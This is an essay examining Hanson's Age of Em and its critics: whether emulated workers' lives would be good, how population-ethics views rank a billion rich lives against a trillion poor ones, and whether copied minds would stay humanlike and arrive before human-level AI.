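Caplan thought docile ems would be good news because humans would be rich and safe. He wrote on Econlib that he hoped the Age of Em would come, though he thought it extremely unlikely. He judged this future by the lives of biological humans, and complained that Hanson had assumed, without saying so, that ems were as human as anyone else.

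If docile ems are conscious, the value of their lives depends on what makes a life good. Suppose one of them enjoys her work, wants nothing else, and has no close friends. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, would say her life is good. So would someone who thinks a good life is getting what you want. But many philosophers believe that friendship, love and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them, and would say her life lacks a great deal.

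Nobody tricked her into being content, since the human she was copied from already had that temperament. We don't usually say that a contented workaholic would have been better off never being born. Her life could be worth living on any of these theories, though it would be narrow, and a world with only a few hundred personalities might contain very little besides narrow lives.

### Uploads who want to live but aren't happy

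The mathematician Stuart Armstrong raised the harder case of unhappy uploads that selection had made keen to stay alive. Uploads that don't care whether they survive tend to disappear, so selection leaves those that want to live, whether or not they enjoy their lives.

Hanson replied that it sounded as if Armstrong thought the typical human life in history, and the typical animal's, had not been worth living. If so, Hanson said, Armstrong must see people like himself as rare exceptions, and would naturally want to stop the future from changing too much. Armstrong answered that he would prefer past lives to have been better than for there to have been more of them. He said he would eagerly accept a future with no mathematicians, no men, no academics and nobody like him if that avoided the Malthusian one. He wanted more excitement, freedom and fun. He also thought a moral theory needed to be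 consistent only about the future, and didn't have to decide whether his own existence justified his ancestors' suffering.

Armstrong also objected to the number of deaths. An upload at subsistence has nothing to spare, so losing one contract could end its life. Hanson said that almost any competitive world contains a lot of death if we define death broadly and look at a large enough scale. Whether it terrifies people depends on their psychology and how they think of it.

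Hanson's question is a good challenge to people who object to subsistence as such, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's example. The uploads in that example are unhappy by definition, so someone can think most medieval peasants had good lives and still think these uploads would not. Hanson could also have replied that natural selection gave humans their wish to live regardless of whether they were happy. If selection makes an upload's wish to live worthless as evidence that its life is good, so is ours. We would have to look for other evidence, such as how people feel from one hour to the next, and we could ask uploads about that as well.

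### Agreeing, wanting and living well

Arguments about uploads' welfare often conflate three claims: that a copy agreed to exist, that it wants to go on living, and that its life is good. Hanson based the verdict in his 1994 essay on the first claim. The abstract adds the second with his prediction that most uploads would value life "even when life is hard or short". Neither claim establishes that an upload's life is good.

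The original agrees to the copying before the copy starts its new job. The contract lawyer who refused to make copies for less than $10,000 was thinking about what their lives would be like, but other people might not. One participant in *Superintelligence 18* observed that egoists who don't identify with their copies could agree to copying with no assurances about what would happen to the copies. Since a few willing originals can supply the whole market, careless ones could end up with as many copies as considerate ones. A simple safeguard would be to decide by lottery, after the copying, whether the original or the copy takes the new job, so that even an egoist would want to know what the job was like.

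Uploads could also agree because the alternative was worse. The same participant thought that some uploads facing starvation would accept drastic experiments on their minds in return for little more than a promise not to leave them in abject pain. Their consent would show that they preferred the experiment to starving, but not whether either was good for them.

A wish to go on living is better informed, because it comes from the person living the life. But people have other reasons to stay alive, such as finishing a project or looking after someone. A middle-aged translator who read Armstrong and Hanson's exchange couldn't say whether the good in life so far had outweighed the bad. The translator saw no reason to create another person to live the same life, but still wanted to go on living, mentioning a husband, a cat and an upcoming holiday.

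Wanting something is also different from enjoying it. On Econlib, Caplan quotes Hanson reporting research in which people expected that they would choose money over sleep, a shorter commute, or time with friends and family, even though they expected to be less happy as a result. If people knowingly choose things that make them less happy, uploads could choose to keep working for similar reasons.

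A hypothetical example shows how selection could affect this evidence. Suppose 1,000 people might become uploads at the subsistence wage. Half of them would have good lives, and 450 of these would want to go on living. The other 500 would have bad lives, and only 50 of these would want to go on. If uploads are copies of those who want to live, 90 percent of them have good lives, so at this stage the wish to live is strong evidence that a life is good.

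Now suppose the 50 are slightly more productive, perhaps because they worry about mistakes, and their numbers grow by 1 percent relative to the others in each period. After about 440 periods, 90 percent of all uploads have bad lives, though every one of them still wants to live. If the happy uploads were more productive instead, bad lives would almost disappear. So the wish to live remains good evidence of a good life only as long as selection doesn't favour unhappy workers.

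### Bostrom on enjoyable work

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked which mood would make uploads most productive. He warned readers not to imagine how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families. An upload's mood would be easy to change with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, so we could infer little about how it felt from its living conditions. In a lightly regulated economy, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood earned them the most.

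This assumes more control than owners have in *The Age of Em*, where nobody can edit a mind. But owners could choose whom to copy based on temperament, or save a worker's mind on an unusually good morning and start every copy from that saved state.

Bostrom thought the happiness surveys gave some reason for hope. If people in most places and jobs are at least moderately happy, moderate happiness has probably been useful to human minds, and it might be useful to uploads as well. He considered this weak evidence, because a disposition that helped hunter-gatherers might not help a modified upload in a virtual office. Cheerful people may be prone to fanciful thinking that most employers don't want. The best attitude for most jobs might be a sullen or anxious determination to finish without making mistakes.

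In that case uploads' lives could be much worse than those of the poor in the past. Bostrom asked readers to imagine running on a steep treadmill, muscles aching and gasping for air. A timer shows that the next break, which will also be the runner's death, is more than 49 years away.

Bostrom also gave the hopeful case, with healthy uploads working in virtual mountaintop palaces or beside blue lagoons. If the most productive state for most jobs is "joyful eagerness", the upload economy could be close to paradise. He said only that we don't know whether either outcome is likely.

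Many people at the top of their professions seem to love what they do, which is some evidence that copies of Hanson's few hundred most productive people would work with joyful eagerness. But those who hate a profession usually leave it before they reach the top, so we see mostly the ones who enjoy it. Caplan's objection about workers who are free to quit applies here too. Different jobs may also suit different moods. A designer might do better work when cheerful, and a contract lawyer looking for errors might do better when slightly anxious.

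The size of the difference also matters. If happy and unhappy workers were equally productive, making them happy would cost nothing, and a weak law or an owner's mild preference might be enough to ensure their happiness. If unhappy workers earned 5 percent more, someone would have to give up that 5 percent to keep workers happy, and stop competitors from taking it.

Bostrom wanted some person or institution to have the power to intervene if things went badly. He also suggested an escape hatch that would let uploads die if their lives became permanently worse than death. The hatch would help the runner on the treadmill, who wishes she had never been born. It wouldn't help Armstrong's unhappy uploads, because they want to live. Selection would tend to favor uploads like these, since lineages whose members used the hatch would shrink.

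### A billion rich lives or a trillion poor ones

People who agree about how good each upload's life is could still disagree about the value of the whole population. Suppose we could measure welfare on a scale where zero is a life neither better nor worse for the person than no life at all, and 100 is an excellent life. The table compares a billion people at 100 with a trillion uploads in three conditions.

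| World | Total welfare | Average welfare | Total with a critical level of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion lives at 100 | 100 billion | 100 | 98 billion |
| A trillion lives at 1 | 1 trillion | 1 | −1 trillion |
| A trillion lives at −1 | −1 trillion | −1 | −3 trillion |
| A trillion workers with no consciousness | 0 | no lives to average | 0 |

The total view adds up everyone's welfare, so it ranks the trillion lives at 1 above the billion at 100. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. However large and happy a population is, the total view implies that some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit found this very hard to accept, as most people do.

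The average view avoids the conclusion but has other problems. If a trillion uploads with lives at 99 joined the billion people at 100, the average would fall to just over 99, so on this view, creating those excellent lives would make things worse. If everyone alive were in agony at −100, adding people at −99 would raise the average and so would count as an improvement.

On a critical-level view, a new life is an improvement only if its welfare is above some level, here 2. Subtracting 2 from each life before adding turns the trillion lives at 1 into a loss of a trillion. A billion lives of agony at −100 would be a smaller loss, of 102 billion. The view therefore implies that a billion tortured people would be better than a trillion people whose lives are slightly worth living, which many would find worse than the conclusion it was meant to avoid.

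Very small differences in welfare can change the rankings. The total view ranks the trillion uploads above the billion people as long as each upload's welfare is above 0.1. A critical level of 2 raises that threshold to about 2.1, and no survey could distinguish a life at 1 from a life at 3.

Hanson doesn't have to accept that uploads would be near these limits, because he was describing low incomes, while Parfit was describing lives barely worth living. If ems are as comfortable as Hanson expected, their welfare might be 50. A trillion of them would then have a total welfare of 50 trillion, or 48 trillion after subtracting the critical level, and only the average view would rank the billion people higher. If their lives are like the runner's on the treadmill, all three views count against them. Much of the dispute about value therefore depends on what the lives would be like.

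Someone who isn't sure whether the uploads' lives are good can still use the total view. If the uploads' welfare will be either 1 or −1, their expected total is higher than the billion people's as long as the chance of −1 is below 45 percent.

Unconscious workers would have no welfare, so a trillion of them would add no value on the total view. A reader of Caplan's Econlib review suggested making such ems by keeping the intellect and removing self-awareness, which would also end any need to frighten or motivate them. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that engineers could remove while leaving the rest working. Conscious lives with welfare of exactly 0 also add nothing on the total view, but unlike the unconscious workers, a trillion of them would count as a loss of 2 trillion with a critical level of 2.

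The comparison also depends on what counts as one life. Suppose the plumber in *The Age of Em* makes a thousand copies that each gain 0.01 of welfare from two hours of enjoyable work. Together they add 10 to total welfare. On a view with a critical level of 2, they subtract 1,990 if each copy is a separate life. They still add 10 on that view if they are all part of the plumber's own life, as they might be for someone who thinks of ending a copy as forgetting an afternoon.

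Hanson's comparison added ems to a human population instead of replacing it. If a trillion uploads at welfare level 1 join the billion people at level 100, nobody loses anything and a trillion people gain lives worth living. Total welfare rises to 1.1 trillion, while the average falls from 100 to about 1.1. People who dislike the result have to explain what is wrong with adding lives that are good for those who live them and harm nobody else.

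One answer is that never existing isn't a loss to anyone. Hanson rejected this in *Superintelligence 18*. When a participant proposed abundance for everyone, he replied that this would require strict limits on population growth, which would mean abundance for those who already exist and the worst poverty possible for those who don't yet. But someone who is never created can't be poor. Some philosophers think that creating a good life doesn't make the world better, although creating a bad one makes it worse. On that view, the trillion lives at 1 add nothing, and if one upload in a hundred has a life at −1 instead, creating the trillion makes the world worse by 10 billion.

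## How long copied minds would stay human

If uploads stopped being like us, it would be much harder to judge whether their lives were good. In *The Age of Em* they stay recognisably human because nobody can yet take minds apart, which also prevents Bostrom's mindless outsourcers from appearing. The dispute over the value of upload economies therefore depends heavily on how long that period lasts.

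### Why brains might stay opaque

In 1994, Hanson pointed out that evolution has mostly left the brain's old, complex systems alone and added new abilities by wrapping those systems in extra modules. He expected engineers who understood the brain poorly to do the same. A person might rely heavily on computer agents, visual pre-processors and private databases, yet keep the same underlying motives and abilities.

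By 2016 Hanson was comparing the brain to a tangle of old software. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a message to an Extropian e-mail list, Hanson (2016) asked another member, Rafal Smigrodzki, to imagine dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago. Their source code, which programmers write and can read, was gone. Only the object code was left, the translated version that a computer can run but people can barely follow. He thought it would be very hard to work out from these programs how to write one general program that did the same jobs.

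Smigrodzki expected brains to be easier. He argued that they are minor variations on one design and organise themselves from a few principles, so someone who learned those principles could build a generic human mind. He also pointed out that a few hundred electrodes and some software can already bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and move a limb. Engineers working on an em could read the state of every cell. They might keep its most important memories and clear out the clutter that makes old minds inflexible.

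Hanson replied that Smigrodzki didn't know whether brains are more modular than ordinary software, or whether a few principles would be enough without masses of other detail. That seems right, since a device that moves a limb uses signals from the brain without anyone understanding how the brain produces them. But Hanson's own view also depended on an analogy, and Smigrodzki had a good point about access. Neuroscientists have never been able to watch every cell in a working human brain, so their slow pace is a poor guide to how fast they would progress if they could.

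### Endless experiments

Tom West, the Econlib reader who suggested removing ems' self-awareness, accepted Hanson's answer that nobody knows of a part to remove, but added that nobody is close to emulating a brain either. He couldn't imagine anyone doing so without a vastly better understanding of every component, and said that afterwards there would be "an infinite number of beings to experiment upon".

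The first point is weaker, because Hanson's method requires good models of small units but very little knowledge of how they work together. The second, which Scott Alexander also made in his Slate Star Codex review, is harder to answer. Brain science is slow today partly because invasive experiments can kill people and partly because governments object to them. With ems, researchers could run randomised trials on thousands of copies and reload any that died. At a thousand times human speed, a trial that lasts a month for its subjects takes about 44 minutes, so a laboratory could run 12,000 of them consecutively in a year.

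Such changes would also be profitable. A reader of *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to the review, imagined researchers who find a way to run one em with 10 percent less processing power and charge its copies 5 percent of their wages for the improvement. The lawyer who works for $8,000 a year spends $7,000 of it on running costs. The improvement saves her $700 and the licence costs about $400, so she can charge $7,700, a price her unmodified rivals can't match. If the elasticity of demand is 2, clients hire about 169,000 lawyers at that price and the researchers collect about $67 million a year. If it is 0.5, they collect about $1.4 million, which might still pay for many trials.

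Trial and error can improve something that nobody understands. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But breeding mostly adjusts what is already there, and trial-and-error research on copied minds would do the same, at least at first.

In the book, Hanson expected almost all wages to have fallen close to the cost of hardware by the time engineers had a thousand useful mind tweaks. He thought ems might enlarge or shrink particular regions of their brains, but he ruled out useful reorganisation. Because the brain's design is so complex, he thought ems would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, and more likely to lose some of their inclination towards things like art, sex or parenting. He expected the longest-lasting features to be those that support social life, those that serve as shared standards between minds, and those that humans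 share with most mammals. An em that dropped a shared standard such as ordinary language would find it hard to work with anyone else.

On this account, the opacity of brains protects ems' abilities more than their desires. An em might keep the ability to fall in love but never want to. Employers wouldn't need to tweak brains to get such workers, since they could copy people who already cared about little except work. Bostrom's second world, where the workers are conscious but have no fun, could therefore arrive while brains were still completely opaque.

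### Alexander's drugged workers

Alexander thought even crude tweaks could take ems most of the way to Bostrom's first world. He took his picture of the end point from the philosopher Nick Land and called it the Ascended Economy. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the human race, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, because each replacement raises profits. Banks that exist only to grow replace the shareholders. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing with nobody left to benefit from it.

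On Slate Star Codex, Alexander places the em economy partway between our world and this one. Hanson had suggested that many of the most productive ems might accept a tweak that reduced their interest in sex. Alexander replied that high doses of the antidepressant Paxil can already do that, and he expected employers to go much further. Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate, but they are addictive and can damage health. Those drawbacks would matter little to an employer whose workers have no bodies and can be restored from a backup if their minds are damaged. Employers could also limit the effect to useful parts of the brain, so that a worker's attention never drifted from the task.

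The worst step would be control of an em's reward centre, the part of the brain that makes experiences feel good. Alexander thought a worker whose boss had that control would be in a more abject condition than a slave. Such a worker would never want to think about anything except the job. He saw "almost no interesting difference" between a world of these workers and the Ascended Economy, and wasn't sure what it would mean to call these workers conscious.

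His moral judgment was milder, however. He could regard the whole economy as morally neutral if the workers either felt nothing or were always content. Ordinary humans might live well on their investments in small enclaves within it.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson used Alexander himself as a counterexample. Alexander had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still wrote long, careful essays. Hanson thought an em economy would want many copies of him, pretty much as he was. He doubted that Alexander would get more done overall if he took drugs to forget about sex and stop his mind from wandering.

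Hanson said he couldn't see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era, though he offered no long-term assurances. He argued that breaks make people more productive, and that the effect doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind neglects the immediate task but finds hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and handle office politics, and love and sex help people form relationships. Hanson argued that these habits and mental abilities survived because they made our ancestors more competitive, so he expected employers to repair and reuse them.

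Hanson's reply only partly addresses Alexander's argument. Hanson accused him of seeing no value in people who focus on their work, but Alexander's main example was an em that could not think about anything else. The reply is stronger on productivity, at least for skilled jobs, because a lawyer who checks a contract for problems nobody has thought of needs her mind to wander a little.

But most ems at any moment are spurs, which last a few hours. A spur has no career to plan and often no colleagues to win over. An employer could leave the original plumber from the earlier example undrugged, so that he rests, learns and perhaps falls in love, and drug the other 999 each morning for their two-hour jobs. Most plumbers at work would then resemble Alexander's ems, and only the original, who survives and remembers the day, would resemble Hanson's.

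### Losing one valued feature or a million

A blogger discussing these worries in 2017 asked when competition would remove something we value. What we value might be a single feature, perhaps consciousness, which a mind loses in one step, or it might be made up of many small features, which a mind can lose a few at a time. The blogger thought the truth was probably somewhere in between.

A single feature would disappear only if minds without it were cheaper and somebody was willing to make them. If people agreed on what the feature was and could test for it, they could ban such minds or limit their numbers, but they might not care enough to do so. The blogger compared them to people who once feared that cameras would steal their souls, and who lost interest in their souls when cameras became useful. Happiness is a more worrying example because it is real but hard to measure. Farming may have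 permanently made people less happy, and preventing that would have required unusual global cooperation.

The blogger suggested that the authorities might tolerate minds without the feature until they made up about 1 percent of the population. That would be too late if uploading itself destroyed the feature. If uploads doubled every month while the number of humans stayed the same, uploads would grow from 1 percent of all minds to half in less than seven months. Humans, working at human speed, would have to agree on a response in that time.

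If a later change to existing ems removed the feature, other ems could respond. The blogger expected altered ems to spread slowly, because such changes would bring only small gains in efficiency. That may be too optimistic when wages are at subsistence, because the lawyer whose rivals charge $300 less soon can't pay for her hardware. But even if the altered ems took over in the same seven months, an em running at a thousand times human speed would have about 550 subjective years to stop them.

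Small features are harder to protect. Suppose an em can give up a millionth of the features it cares about and get twice as much of all the others. It would probably accept, and the next offer would look just as good. If it kept accepting, it would eventually have almost nothing left. Bostrom's outsourcers disappear in roughly this way, one useful service at a time. No single trade seems worth banning, and to enforce a ban, officials would have to inspect nearly all software and understand it well enough that no one could mislead them. The blogger found one small consolation, which is that selfish ems would have little reason to take the single step of giving up their last valued feature.

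Opaque brains would prevent many of these trades, because engineers couldn't separate a millionth of a mind from the rest. This opacity would also make it harder to test for a single feature such as consciousness. So while it lasts, ems are safer from gradual redesign, but nobody can be sure that the first uploads have what we value.

### A short era for fast minds

In his 1994 essay, Hanson said the upload era would end when human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs, or when people understood brains well enough to change them substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of minds. He found it particularly hard to see beyond that point.

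Hanson extrapolated the book's figure of a year or two from the eras of foragers, farmers and industry, so it is not an estimate of how long it would take to understand brains.

In a blog post, *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson made one tentative guess about what might follow the em era. He described a pattern in which new ways of calculating and communicating appear around the middle of each era and help make the next one possible. Foragers developed reasoning and language, farmers developed mathematics and writing, and industrial societies developed computers and electronic communication. Ems might similarly develop a language for expressing and manipulating brain states, which would let them share thoughts and use extra hardware to work out new ones. Hanson called this a crude speculation from three data points, but if he was right, minds would start to become transparent about halfway through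 the em era, after six months or a year.

An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience between 500 and 1,000 years before the halfway point. Hanson remarked in 1994 that fast uploads would write history from their own point of view, and that history "cares little about how many times the earth spins".

A short era can therefore contain an enormous amount of life. Suppose the number of ems doubles every month until there are a trillion, and all of them run at a thousand times human speed. Their total experience is about

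10¹² × (1/12 of a year ÷ ln 2) × 1,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ years.

Roughly a hundred billion humans have ever been born. If they lived 40 years on average, the ems would experience about 30 times as much life as all those humans combined. Anyone who thinks the ems' lives are worth living, and that adding good lives makes the world better, has no reason to discount those lives just because they fit into two calendar years.

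But far more experience could come after the em era than during it. A trillion minds running at the same speed for the next million years would experience about 8 million times as much as the ems had. For someone who shares Bostrom's concern about lost opportunities, the most important fact about the em era would be what it led to. Hanson could be entirely right about ems' lives and still have said very little about most of the future. He accepted this limit in his exchange with Caplan, writing that even if humans survived the age of em, he could say little about what might happen to them afterwards.

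Speed also weakens the protection that opacity gives. Scientists have known since about 1890 that the brain consists of separate nerve cells. Em researchers working at a thousand times human speed could do as many years of research as have passed since then in about seven weeks, and their experiments would run as fast as they did. Brains would stay opaque for two calendar years only if 2,000 years of research by some of the ablest minds ever copied failed to explain them.

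In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson considered whether being able to inspect and vary emulated brains would hasten ordinary AI, meaning AI not copied from a brain. He doubted that it would even double the pace of research, comparing it to learning to program by studying other people's object code, which is very hard. Even if it did, he expected the em economy to double at least five times first. With monthly doubling, five doublings would take about five months of calendar time, but ems would experience at least five centuries. That is long enough for many generations of ems to live and retire, but fairly short if human nature lasts only that long and everything afterward is different.

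### Would copied brains come first?

Hanson's view that brain emulation will come before human-level AI has become harder to defend. He told Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing* that emulation might plausibly arrive within the next century, well before he expected ordinary AI to reach human level. The book assumes that AI is less than halfway to human abilities when the first ems appear.

Alexander objected to this in his 2016 review on Slate Star Codex. He noted that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, and that Hanson had set aside their published forecasts and relied on his own informal conversations with experts. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning would be ready. Alexander also argued that engineers usually build a machine of their own before they can copy the biological version. The Wright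 brothers' first plane did not flap its wings, and car engines do not imitate muscles. At the time, researchers were still struggling to simulate a tiny worm convincingly.

Since then, emulation has advanced but is still very far from reproducing a human brain. In 2024, neuroscientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Other researchers have used the diagram to build a simplified simulation that reproduces some of the fly's responses to taste and touch, but a wiring diagram leaves out much of what happens inside each cell. AI systems already do a good deal of professional work, including programming. On present evidence, AI looks much more likely than emulation to reach human-level ability first.

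Hanson has not dropped the scenario, and he gave a talk on it at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico in 2026. His main defence, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, is that no single team is likely to invent an AI that can do everything. He thought that would require a far larger leap than computer science has seen in a long while. If AI instead takes over one kind of work after another, there should still be jobs for ems whenever they arrive. He thought most of his analysis would still be relevant even if ems earned only 10 percent of the world's income at first.

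This is a reasonable defence of the wage argument, because ems would compete for whatever jobs were left and copying would still push their pay towards subsistence. But gradual progress can also automate nearly all work before emulation is ready. If AI took over half of the remaining work every ten years, only about 3 percent would be left after 50 years, half the time Hanson allowed for emulation.

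How long copied minds would stay human also depends on whether AI or brain emulation arrives first. If capable AI systems already existed, they could help scientists emulate a brain and then analyze how it works, so minds might be redesigned very soon after they were first copied. There might be no upload era at all by Hanson's 1994 definition, since cheap human-level AI was one of the two things that would end it. People might still upload themselves to live longer, but employers would have little reason to pay for large numbers of copied workers.
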